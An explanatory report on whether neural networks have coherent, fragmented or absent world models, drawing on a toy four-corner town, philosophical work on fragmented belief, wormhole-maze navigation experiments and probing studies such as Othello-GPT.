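# When a neural network has a fragmented world model and when it has none

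## What a world model is and what it would be to have one in pieces

A world model is an internal stand-in for some part of the world, such as a city, a board game, a planetary system or the situation in a story. It is something inside a person, an animal or a machine that changes in step with that part of the world, and behaviour depends on it.

Researchers disagree about whether neural networks have world models. Some networks predict the next move of a game, the next turn of a taxi ride or the next word of a text with very few mistakes, and researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Olah infer that a large language model must contain something like a small model of reality. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* reports a different view, that the networks rely on "bags of heuristics", simple rules that each give the right output in a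 limited set of cases but together can cover many. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that give almost flawless directions in Manhattan yet contradict themselves about its streets.

One response is that such a network does have a world model, only in pieces. Whether this differs in substance from saying it has no world model, or only in tone, depends on a few definitions.

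### Sequence models, activations and states

A sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the items before it. The items might be moves in a chess record, or words and parts of words in a text. Vafa and colleagues point out that such a network could in principle replace a surveyor. One could train it to predict the next turn from the turn-by-turn directions of many trips through a city, without ever showing it a map. If the network learns the street plan from this training, its predictions can be used to find routes.

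The network outputs a probability for every possible next item. Networks of this kind rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted when its probability is above a small threshold. In this report, a network "offers" a move only in that sense.

Between the input and the prediction, the network computes activations. *Language Models as World Models* (2024), a talk by the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas, outlines how this works in language models. The network assigns every word a long list of numbers, recomputes the lists layer after layer, and derives its prediction from the final list for the last word. These numbers are the activations, and they are computed afresh each time the network runs. The weights are a separate set of numbers, fixed after training. Since the weights are the same for every trip, any information the network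 has about the current trip must be in the activations. Nobody assigns the activations a meaning in advance, so finding out whether they have one takes experiments.

The *state* of a domain is the set of facts that determine what can happen next, such as the current board in a game or the current street corner in a city. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds generators of three-dimensional scenes, uses the word as physicists and roboticists do, to mean a complete description of the world at a given moment. An agent inside the world gets only observations and never sees the state directly. The same is true of a network that learns from directions, because its input is "east, south, south" and does not include the name of the current corner.

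A *state transition* is the step from one state to the next. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the usual form of the rule, which takes the current state and an action and yields the next state. When the number of states is finite and chance plays no part, the states and rules together form a finite automaton. Vafa and colleagues treat street maps, board games and logic puzzles this way. This setting is useful for testing because many different sequences can lead to the same state, and how that state was reached doesn't affect what can happen next.

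Text has states too, though they are less tidy. Andreas gives the example of a children's story in which Janet and Penny go shopping for a present for Jack. Each sentence updates the state. After "she gave it to him", Jack has the toy and Janet doesn't, although no sentence mentions her losing it. In the story, Penny objects to Janet's plan to buy Jack a top because he already has one. GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, continued with the remark that he will get a top, and then had Janet announce again that she will get him one. The continuation has the right characters, the right topic and a plausible next speaker, but it makes no sense. By 2024, Andreas noted, newer models handled this example, though similar failures were still easy to find.

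### A picture of the present and a simulator of what comes next

The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he proposed that thinking has three steps: translating outside events into symbols, deriving other symbols from them, and translating the result back into events. Machines already did this. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was an arrangement of pulleys and levers that looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations so that its output rose and fell with the water. Craik said the machine and the sea had a similar "relation-structure". An organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives there, much as an engineer can work out whether a bridge will hold before sending a train across.

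Craik's proposal includes both a representation of how things are and the use of that representation to predict events. Later writers separate the two.

In the weak sense, a world model is only a representation of the current state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) deliberately use this sense in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* and leave the effects of actions to future work. Their formal definition requires, roughly, a simple function that recovers a simplified state from the activations. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that doesn't have to predict anything. Its network turns a camera image of a living room into a position on a floor plan, and the position determines what the motors do.

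In the strong sense, a world model simulates what actions would do. Yann LeCun, a well-known advocate of this sense, says in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that such a model enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". Chu and colleagues further distinguish a predictor of single steps from a simulator that chains many steps without breaking the laws of the domain.

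Some models fall between these poles. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell reports a scale, proposed by Andreas, that orders models by the questions one can answer with them. The lowest is a lookup table, a stored list of inputs and outputs with no state shared between entries. A map is next. From a map of the solar system one can work out which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury and Earth will be relative to each other tomorrow. One needs an orrery, a mechanical model whose planets move, for that. To find out how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier, one needs a simulator that includes forces. Mitchell doubts that a lookup table should be called a model at all. Li and colleagues are firmer. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to call that a model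 of the game, so they refuse to infer a world model from perfect accuracy. Vafa and colleagues instead define recovery of a world by outputs alone. By their definition, a network has recovered a world if the sequences it can generate are exactly the valid ones, so a table with enough entries would qualify. A fair amount of the disagreement over individual networks comes from this difference between claims about outputs and claims about how the outputs are produced.

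In practice, a system can have a world model in one of the weak and strong senses but not the other. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, separates models for understanding the present situation from models for predicting what follows. A video generator may produce beautiful footage of what happens next but lose track of whatever is out of view, while another system may produce poor pictures of the future even though it infers a compact and useful state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that language models may gain implicit knowledge about states from next-word prediction, and that further training on records of actions and their results can turn this knowledge into better predictions of consequences.

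Still, the gap is narrower for sequence models than it may look. To represent the right corner after a long list of turns, a network has to work out somehow what each turn did. So it needs some knowledge of state transitions, at least for moves that have been made. The strong sense also requires this knowledge for moves that haven't been made yet.

In work on video and robotics, "world model" now usually means a whole system rather than something to look for inside one. World Labs sorts these systems into renderers, which output images; simulators, which output states; and planners, which output actions.

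### Coherence, accuracy and six possible verdicts

A model is accurate if it agrees with the world and coherent if it agrees with itself. Craik writes that any working model is an analogy, so it must break down somewhere, either by showing properties that the real process lacks or by lacking properties that the real process has. Every model is therefore inaccurate to some degree. His example of incoherence is a set of neural patterns that amount to A = B, B = C and A ≠ C, which clash and can't all stay active together.

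If a system's answers contradict one another, at least one must be wrong, because the world doesn't contradict itself. But consistent answers can also be wrong. Mitchell notes that people form and reason with models of the imaginary worlds of science fiction, which can be coherent while matching nothing real. A system can also be very accurate but incoherent, since a single contradiction among ten thousand answers barely lowers its average accuracy.

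One might reach any of six verdicts about a network and a given domain. A *coherent and correct* world model is a single stand-in for the state that is consistent with itself and with the domain. A *false* world model is just as self-consistent but fits a world other than the real one. A *coarse* world model is coherent but merges states that really differ. Craik warned that a symbol is liable to mislead if it stands for two distinct kinds of thing, but coarseness needn't be a defect. The vacuum cleaner's floor plan leaves out nearly everything in the living room but is detailed enough for cleaning the carpet.

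A *local* world model operates only for some inputs or some part of the domain, and doesn't contradict itself there. Li and colleagues base the term on cases like a language model tuned on descriptions of actions in a small, closed setting. Researchers could recover the state of that setting from the model's activations, but had no evidence that this state mattered when the model processed unrelated text. Li and colleagues speculate that local models may be the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems. A model can also be restricted to certain actions, which makes it partial but not necessarily inconsistent. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) has a language model first list the actions that a situation makes available, and then predict the results of those actions only. This made search more efficient, but leaving actions off the list introduced a bias.

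A *fragmented* world model consists of several partial models, each coherent within its range, that disagree where they overlap or are never combined. The parable of the blind men and the elephant arguably fits this kind of model better than it fits a bag of heuristics, which is what Quanta Magazine uses it to illustrate and says networks have *instead of* world models. In the parable, one man feels the trunk and concludes that the animal is like a snake, while another feels a leg and thinks of a tree. The man at the leg has more than a rule of thumb. He has a small, consistent idea of something like a tree trunk, from which he could predict what his hand would meet a little higher up. But his idea and his neighbour's are about the same animal and can't both be right.

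The last verdict is that a world model is *absent*, which means the outputs come from a lookup table, from heuristics that track no state, or from something that ignores the history.

Li and colleagues think many networks may combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics, in which case the world model explains only part of a network's behaviour.

Some recent papers use "fragmented" in a different sense. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, apply it to software agents built around a language model, because the parts of such an agent's world model are spread across prompts, weights, databases, tools and controller code. This makes the whole hard for engineers to inspect and update. But parts stored separately can still be consistent, as a firm's accounts can be when they are kept in five offices, and a single network stored in one file can be full of contradictions.

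### A town with four corners

A town with only four corners, laid out in a square, is enough to distinguish most of these cases. Corner A is in the north-west, B in the north-east, C in the south-west and D in the south-east. The only streets are the sides of the square, so a traveller can go east or south from A, west or south from B, north or east from C, and north or west from D. Every trip starts at A. The traveller can reach D in two moves, either by going east and then south through B, or by going south and then east through C. The state is the traveller's current corner. Both routes end in the same state, so the same moves are possible after either.

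Five systems receive the moves so far and offer next moves.

| System | At B, after east | At D, after east-south | At D, after south-east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map | west, south | north, west | north, west |
| Stored list of routes | west, south | north, west | north, west |
| Patchwork | west, south | north, west | north, west, east |
| False map | west, south | north, west, east | north, west, east |
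| Stateless system | all four | all four | all four |

The correct map tracks only the current corner and updates it after each move. Its four corners, with two exits each, are enough to describe trips of any length.

The stored list has a separate entry for every possible history. Because each corner has two exits, the number of histories doubles with every move, and the list needs 1,023 entries to give the right next moves throughout all trips of up to ten moves. Its outputs match the map's exactly for those ten moves, but it has no entries for later moves. If the town closed the street between B and D, deleting that one street from the map would correct every answer that depends on it, whereas someone would have to change each affected entry in the list by hand.

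The patchwork is right nearly everywhere, but it gives a nonexistent street running east from D, only when the trip came by south-east. One natural explanation is that it has two partial maps, one for the way through B and one for the way through C. Each map is consistent, but they disagree about D and nothing reconciles them. However, a stored list with one misprinted entry would produce the same row of the table. So "fragmented", like "absent", is a claim about how the answers arise, and the answers in the table aren't enough to establish it.

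The false map shows the non-existent street at D whichever route the trip took to get there, so it is wrong after both routes. The patchwork is wrong after only one, which makes it more accurate but less coherent. Ranking the two by their share of correct answers would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by self-consistency.

In the town, a system that tracked only whether the traveller was on the north or the south side would have a coarse world model. It would always be right about north and south, but would have to offer either both east and west everywhere or neither. A system that tracked the corner on trips between A, B and D, but lost it as soon as a trip went through C, would have a local world model.

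The stateless system ignores the trip and always offers all four moves, half of which don't exist. Because it gives the same answer everywhere, it never contradicts itself about D, but it also doesn't distinguish D from B. One could describe it as a coarse model that has merged all four corners into one, but then there is no state left to represent. A single question is enough to show the error here, because no corner has four exits. In larger domains, the error can be harder to detect. Vafa and colleagues consider a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until the whole grid is full. They also consider a system that always gives each column the same probability, and so contains no information about the board. If the grid is a thousand rows high, columns are so seldom full that this system predicts a valid next move in more than 99 per cent of states.

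## Fragmented beliefs and inconsistent mental maps in people

People contradict themselves about places too, and we don't usually conclude that they have no idea where anything is. The philosopher David Lewis writes in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he used to think Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees.

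Any two of his three beliefs could be true together, but all three couldn't, even if the directions are only approximate. If the street is at most 20 degrees off east-west and the railway at most 20 degrees off north-south, they still meet at an angle of at least 50 degrees, which is far from parallel.

Lewis explains that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, which were active in different situations and never all at once. One fragment contained the direction of the street, another the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment therefore describes a possible town. In one, the street and the railway both run roughly east-west, and in the other, roughly north-south.

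In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a person with contradictory beliefs would seem committed to believing everything. Some logicians wanted to weaken the rules of inference for this reason. Lewis keeps the rules but forbids mixing premises from different fragments. He proposes that something is true according to a person's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment. By this standard, Lewis believed each of his three sentences but never their conjunction. He also mentions a stricter standard, which requires every fragment to agree. By that standard, he believed that the street and the railway were parallel but had no view about which way either ran.

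### Situations that select a fragment

Other philosophers have built a general theory of belief on such cases. Robert Stalnaker held in *Inquiry* (1984) that a person can be in several belief states at once, and believes whatever any one of them entails. The thesis of *The Fragmented Mind* (2021), a collection edited by Borgoni, Kindermann and Onofri, is that a person's overall belief state divides into sub-states that needn't form a consistent system. The rival view is called "unity" in the book's introduction.

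Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, make the theory more precise. They compare two telephone books with the same listings, one sorted by name and the other by number. A hacker who has a number can quickly find its owner only in the second. Human memory works similarly. In their example, Jack can't come up with the name of the person in apartment 23-H, yet when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately answers that she is the person in 23-H. Saying simply that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives there predicts that he can answer both questions, while saying that he doesn't believe it predicts that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore describe him with an *access table*, in which each row pairs a kind of situation with the information available to him in it.

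Rows can conflict, though Jack's don't because one of them is empty. In a reworking of Lewis's example, Andy treats Charing Cross Road as running east-west whenever he walks to Leicester Square, and as running north-south whenever he goes by train. In another example from the same source, a witness to a crime confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but just as confidently helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless face.

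The witness acts without hesitating, whereas someone unsure about the beard would hesitate. Elga and Rayo imagine a second witness with the opposite pattern, who picks beardless men and has the artist draw a beard. "Believes both" describes the two witnesses equally well, so it doesn't predict what either will do. To predict that, one has to say which belief operates when.

One obvious explanation for fragmented beliefs is that checking every belief against every other takes more capacity than people have. Egan (2008), in *Seeing and believing*, argues that fragmentation could be good even for people with capacity to spare, because of how they form beliefs. Perception produces beliefs at once and is sometimes wrong, and a false belief presumably does less damage if it can't immediately affect all the others. Still, the theory doesn't treat fragmentation as an ideal. Rayo and Elga, in *Fragmentation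 and logical omniscience*, require some coherence within each part of a divided mind, and they hold that rational people will often have to think in ways that bring the parts closer together.

### The objection that fragments explain too easily

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that the theory only redescribes what it is supposed to explain. He adapts Lewis's example to a man called Magellan, who believes that Apple Street runs north-south, that Banana Street runs east-west, and that the two are parallel. According to the theory, Magellan acts on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. If "active" means that the fragment is guiding his behaviour, then the theory is just that he acts as if Apple Street runs north-south when he acts as if it does, which is true of anyone and predicts nothing.

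Researchers could instead identify the circumstances. Psychologists know a good deal about which cues bring back which memories, for instance. Norby replies that researchers could then make their predictions from the rules they find, and talk of fragments would add nothing. He also doubts that fragments correspond to real divisions in memory. A picture of an octopus can bring back facts about octopuses and leave beliefs about spiders dormant, although the same memory system probably stores both.

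Norby argues that people sometimes act on things they don't believe, so a defender can't pick out belief by retreating to the weaker claim that someone who believes a thing acts on it in at least some circumstances. Suppose somebody says that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. A listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving, and so act in that conversation as if the tooth were gold.

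Elga and Rayo concede part of this. They say that if the rows of an access table are too narrow, the table merely lists things the person is disposed to do. The rows have to be narrow enough to capture most of the person's behaviour but broad enough to describe it systematically. Elga and Rayo don't claim that the rows match components of the mind. They borrow an analogy about book buyers who care only that a book ships quickly, not whether the seller kept a copy in a warehouse or printed one on demand.

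This reply seems good enough for Andy. "On foot" is a single condition that covers walks he has never taken, and an observer can tell whether it holds without waiting to see what Andy does about Charing Cross Road. But the theory's neutrality about mechanism makes it less useful for deciding what is inside a network, because a stored list of routes could have an access table too. One could also divide any behaviour into fragments by making the table's rows narrow enough. Murez's chapter *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* describes a dilemma of this kind, in which fragments threaten either to explain little or to be refuted by the evidence.

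### Maps that can't be drawn

Lewis's street is one man's recollection of his own mistake, but psychologists have also looked for such inconsistencies in experiments. Ian Moar and Gordon Bower, in *Inconsistency in Spatial Knowledge* (1983), had people judge the angles at which streets meet. For streets that enclose a triangle, people gave angles that no triangle could have. People tend to remember junctions as closer to right angles than they are, and three right angles add up to 270 degrees, while the angles of a triangle add up to 180. Barbara Tversky suggested in 1993 that "cognitive collage" is often a better name than "cognitive map" for people's knowledge of places, because the pieces come from different viewpoints and needn't fit together.

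When people point towards places they know, they are commonly off by 20 degrees or more, but a blurred yet consistent mental map would also produce errors like that. In *Wormholes in virtual space* (2017), Warren, Rothman and colleagues therefore built a virtual world in which people relying on a consistent map would head in a different direction from people relying on a set of local measurements.

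Participants wore a headset and walked through a virtual hedge maze, 11 metres by 11, with a home position and eight objects such as a cactus and a bookcase. They could see only one object at a time. In one version of the maze, two corridors contained invisible "wormholes". Walking through one took participants to another part of the maze, 6 or 10 metres away, with the maze rotated by 90 degrees. The views on either side matched, so participants could not see the crossing. A control group learned the same maze without wormholes.

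Everyone explored for eight minutes and then practised walking from home to each object along paths without wormholes. These walks gave both groups enough information to place all eight objects on an ordinary flat map. In the tests, some participants walked from one object to another through the corridors. For the others, the hedges vanished once they reached the starting object, and they had to turn towards where they remembered the target being and walk straight to it.

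| Measure | Ordinary maze | Wormhole maze |
|---|---|---|
| Practice trials needed per object | 1.61 | 1.77 |
| Trials on which people took the wormhole route, or the matching route in the ordinary maze | 28% | 84% |
| Average length of route | 12.3 m | 6.4 m |
| Average error of shortcuts, towards the wormhole location | 4° | 37° |
| Departure of the shortcut back from the exact reverse of the shortcut out | 9° | 75° |

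The route and shortcut figures in the table come from trials with targets near the wormholes. The maze was no harder to learn with wormholes, and people made good use of them. Warren and colleagues had calculated that someone who remembered the target where the wormhole seemed to put it would be 45 degrees off, and the 37-degree error is most of that. People didn't set off in all directions, as they would have with no knowledge of distances and angles.

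The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with a single map. On any flat map, the direction from the bookcase to the cactus is the reverse of the direction from the cactus to the bookcase. In the wormhole group, the two shortcuts were 75 degrees away from being opposite. A second experiment with 11 participants compared the remembered direction of each target near a wormhole with those of its neighbours on both sides. In 66 per cent of cases, the target had swapped places with a neighbour.

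No one in the first experiment reported anything odd about the maze, and only one person in the second did, mentioning "wrinkles". Participants in the wormhole group were even willing to draw maps of the maze.

Warren and colleagues conclude that people have a *labelled graph*, a network of places and the paths between them, with a rough length for each path, a rough angle for each junction, and no common coordinate system. A person can plan a shortcut by adding up the lengths and turns along a known path. If two paths imply different positions for the cactus, the graph can contain both. In *Probing the Invariant Structure of Spatial Knowledge*, Ericson and Warren (2020) tested the idea against three rivals in further virtual mazes, and the results also favoured the graph.

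There are two reasons for caution. First, the maze itself has no consistent flat map, so the participants' inconsistent knowledge was partly accurate. Moar and Bower's result doesn't have this problem, because real streets do form triangles. Second, a single map, suitably distorted, might still explain the results. Warren and colleagues reject this possibility because even a distorted map gives each object one position, whereas their participants walked from home to the cactus without error, then aimed metres away from it when starting from the bookcase. But the walks from home were along corridors, which people can follow without knowing any positions. In later modelling, a flat map made by squeezing the labelled graph into two dimensions could predict the shortcuts, even though it can't represent the maze correctly. If people have such a map, their world model is false but not fragmented.

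### What carries over to networks

Contradictions are compatible with having a mental map, but they aren't evidence of one, in people or in networks. The evidence that people have spatial knowledge comes from how they navigate and what they can draw. The people in the wormhole maze chose the shorter of two routes, and their sketches contained 72 per cent of the paths between neighbouring objects, with very few invented ones. Chrastil and Warren, in *From cognitive maps to cognitive graphs* (2014), used the same kind of maze to separate knowledge of a network of paths from memory of particular routes, by testing whether people could find detours they had never walked. Finding such a detour requires knowing how the paths connect, because a memorised chain of turns is no help when the way is blocked. Their participants took the shortest route or detour more often than longer ones with the same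 number of connections, so they also knew something about distances.

As with people, it takes evidence to show that a network has a fragmented world model. The human cases suggest three signs that could distinguish fragments from mere error: beliefs within a fragment are consistent with each other, a stable cue determines which fragment is used, and the person or network resolves conflicts between fragments when they are brought together.

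A fragment is coherent if the answers given under one condition, including answers to new questions, all fit some possible world. Lewis's belief about the street and his belief that the railway was parallel to it together implied a direction for the railway. In the town with four corners, the patchwork system offered a non-existent street east of corner D on trips that had gone south and then east. If that street belongs to a partial map, the system should offer a way back west after taking it, as it does for every other street that runs east. If the directions it offers there fit no possible layout, the mistake doesn't come from a partial map. Some noise is tolerable, since a single participant in the ordinary maze typically varied by nearly 30 degrees from one shortcut to the next.

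An observer must be able to identify the cue without looking at the answer it is meant to explain. This requirement answers the part of Norby's objection about empty predictions. The cue must also be broad enough to cover new cases, as "on foot" is. If the patchwork's error is a misprint in a stored list, it should appear only after the exact history south-east. If it comes from a partial map of the way through C, it should also appear after south, north, south, east, and after any other trip that reaches D through C. Norby would say that the rule about C now fully explains the error. That seems right for this one error, but a partial map also predicts what the system will offer further along the phantom street, which the rule alone doesn't.

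Repair is the change in a person's beliefs when they consider both halves of a contradiction together. When Lewis did this, he came to think that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast-southwest. He could have restored consistency by dropping any one of the three beliefs, but he kept the one both fragments shared, that the two were roughly parallel, and revised the direction of each by about 45 degrees. He couldn't have worked out the right direction from the contradiction alone, so he must have drawn on something else he knew or found out. A stored list wouldn't adjust in this way. Repair also helps with the gold tooth example. If somebody points out to the listener that the tooth isn't gold, he has nothing to revise, because he never believed it was.

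Failure to repair a contradiction is weaker evidence. The people in the wormhole maze could have detected the contradiction each time they walked a loop through a wormhole, but they kept using both halves of it. Warren and colleagues suggest that people reset their running sense of distance and direction when they recognise the cactus, so they never compare the two positions. The experimenters also did not put the conflicting shortcuts side by side and ask which was right. If they had, some participants might well have changed their minds.

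So someone has to connect a network's fragments deliberately. A language model can read two of its own answers in the same text, but if its weights are fixed, any correction lasts only while that text is in its context. A network that takes only turns or moves as input can't be corrected this way. If it fails to represent that two routes end at the same corner, someone has to train it further or change its activations directly.

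## State that can be read from a network's activations

A network that outputs only moves doesn't output which corner the traveller is on, so researchers look for that information in its activations. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input and outputs a fact about the state. If a probe can identify the corner, the activations contain at least enough information to determine it. How much more this shows about the network depends on how much of the computation the probe did.

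### How researchers train and score a probe

To probe a network trained on trips through the town with four corners, a researcher runs it on many trips and saves one layer's activations after the last move of each. The researcher labels each set of activations with the corner where the trip ended, then trains the probe on most of these examples while keeping the network's weights fixed. Testing the probe on the remaining examples shows how well it does on new trips. The researcher repeats this for the other layers.

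The simplest probe is linear. For each corner, it multiplies every activation by a weight specific to that corner and adds up the products. It then picks the corner with the highest total. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with a layer of hidden units between the activations and the answer.

A powerful probe may find things the network doesn't represent. If no two trips produce the same activations, the whole trip can in principle be recovered from them. A probe with enough hidden units and enough examples could then learn to recover the moves and work out the correct corner, even if the network never computed it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task from the activations, as long as they lose no information about the input.

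Hewitt and Liang used *control tasks* to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave every word one of 45 tags at random and kept it the same throughout, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo would not be expected to represent these random tags, so a probe that gets them right has presumably memorised them. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on parts of speech and 92.8 per cent on the random tags, while a linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2. The two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the linear probe's accuracy is much better evidence about ELMo because it did so much worse on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its *selectivity*. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000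 units to 10 raised the nonlinear probe's selectivity from 4.5 points to 16.6 and hardly changed its accuracy on parts of speech.

Control tasks also have a weakness, because they assume that a network's activations can't help with random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompting method that scored 74 per cent on random tags. That score made it look like the least selective method, although other tests in the paper had suggested the opposite.

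Assigning random tags to words is also a poor control when probing for a state, because a state depends on the whole sequence. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a control for small state-tracking tasks, such as counting open brackets or tracking whether a number of items is odd or even. The probe has to learn labels taken from a different sequence. These control probes did no better than a guess based on position in the sequence, while the real ones scored between 94 and 100 per cent. But if the test sequences are new, no probe could predict another sequence's labels, however powerful it was. The control therefore rules out accidental clues more than it rules out the probe's own power as the explanation for a high score. A better check on the probe's power is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. If it does as well there, the network's training contributed nothing to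 the score.

### Othello-GPT

The founding case is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). It is an eight-layer GPT-type network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary tokens, one for each square except the four central ones, which are full from the start. The tokens did not encode that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board at all.

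The main training set had 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the network's most probable move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. A copy trained on championship games, of which the researchers had only about 140,000, predicted an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed from the training set every game that opened with C5, a quarter of the tree of possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent, which rules out a stored list of games but not a set of heuristics.

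Probes were then trained to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" is wrong 47 per cent of the time. On the untrained network, linear probes were wrong on about 27 per cent of squares at best, since even random weights preserve some information about the moves. On the trained network they were still wrong on 20 per cent. Nonlinear probes did little better on the untrained network, with errors of 25 to 26 per cent, but on the trained network their error fell to 1.7 per cent in the seventh layer. This difference is evidence that the nonlinear probes were not working out the board themselves, because a probe that could do so from move information scrambled by random weights should have succeeded on both networks.

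Li and colleagues concluded that the network's activations represented the board, but not in a simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network but labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black and white. Linear probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly with these labels, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white.

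The difference arises because Black and White alternate. A direction in the activations that marks a disc as "mine" therefore stands for black on one move and white on the next. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine "mine or yours" with "whose turn", and reverse the first whenever the second changes. A few hidden units can do that, but a weighted sum can't, so the nonlinear probe had been computing the last and easiest step itself. The case also shows that a failed probe proves little. For a year the evidence suggested that the board had no linear representation, when the researchers had only labelled it in terms the network didn't use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) draws the same lesson from research on grammar, where nonlinear probes recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones.

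Kenneth Li's essay in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, compares Othello-GPT to a crow that sits outside a window, hears two players call out their moves, and starts calling out legal moves itself. In this analogy, finding a good probe is like finding the current position laid out in birdseed on the windowsill. Li also compared the probes for the 64 squares by reducing each probe's weights to a point in three dimensions. For the trained network, the points roughly formed a curved surface, with adjacent squares of the board next to each other.

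The result isn't limited to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello moves, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They tested whether the models' representations could be aligned with one another, without training probes on board labels, and report up to 99 per cent accuracy. This avoids the risk that a probe trained on board labels learns to compute the board itself. But networks trained on the same games could also resemble each other because they learned the same statistics about which moves go together. The alignment results seem to be a different kind of evidence, useful mainly alongside the probes, though Yuan and Søgaard consider them considerably stronger than the earlier work.

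### A definition in terms of maps

Kenneth Li returned to the subject in 2025 with Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg. They define a world model, roughly, as a simple function from activations to a simplified state, which largely formalizes what probing studies do. Their definition splits a network, such as Othello-GPT, in two at some layer and names each part.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Othello-GPT |
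|---|---|---|
| W | the world | a game in progress |
| α | observation, from W to X | writing down the moves |
| X | the input | the list of moves |
| f₁ | first part of the network, from X to Z | the layers up to the cut |
| Z | the activations at the cut | 512 numbers |
| f₂ | second part of the network, from Z to Y | the remaining layers |
| Y | the output | a probability for each next move |
| M | the simplified world | 64 squares, each mine, yours or empty |
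| φ₁ | a simple map from W to M | looking at the board |
| g | a simple map from Z to M | the linear probe |

There are two ways to get from the world to M. One is to look at the board directly (φ₁). The other is to write down the moves (α), run them through the first part of the network (f₁) and apply the probe to the activations (g). If both always give the same result, so that φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, the network contains the world model M.

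The definition depends heavily on the word "simple". If g could be any function, one could choose it arbitrarily and define φ₁ as its output, and every network would contain countless world models. If g is very complicated, the equation mostly shows that the input had enough information to reconstruct M and that the network didn't destroy it. Li and colleagues therefore require both maps to come from classes fixed in advance. For g, the class might be linear functions or the values of single neurons. It is often harder to say what counts as simple for φ₁, and they suggest functions that a person can readily understand.

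### Models already present in the input or the output

The equation can hold for trivial reasons even when the maps are simple, so the definition adds conditions. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple map takes the input X directly to M.

The town with four corners fails this condition. The number of moves east minus the number of moves west is 1 if the traveller is on the east side and 0 if not. Moves south minus moves north gives the other coordinate. Both are linear functions of the list of moves, so a linear probe that finds the corner in a network's activations may only be recovering the input. In Othello, whether a square is occupied also fails, because a square is occupied once somebody has played there. The colours of the discs pass, because they depend on which discs each move trapped.

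Takens's theorem points to a less obvious failure. The theorem covers systems whose state consists of n numbers and follows a smooth rule. Under mild conditions, an observer who sees only one number at each step can reconstruct the full state, up to a smooth distortion, from any 2n + 1 successive observations. The state of a swinging pendulum is its angle and its speed, so five successive readings of the angle are enough. Two closely spaced readings already give a rough value for the speed, since it is nearly proportional to the difference between them. Simple subtraction could therefore explain why a network that receives only angles also represents the speed, even if this looks like a discovery.

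Words are the hardest case because the contexts in which a word appears contain a good deal of information about the world. For example, names of nearby places tend to occur in similar texts. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why this can produce something like a map. If how often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places, even simple word statistics arrange the names on a curved sheet, and a linear probe can read coordinates from it.

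Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much information about the world such statistics contain. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had trained linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from Llama-2, a language model, and took the result as evidence that such models represent the real world coherently. Barenholtz ran the same kind of probe on static word vectors, which summarise the words that usually occur near a given word and involve no processing of the sentence. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the static vectors scored 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of places, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2. They scored 0.42 to 0.57 for the year historical figures died.

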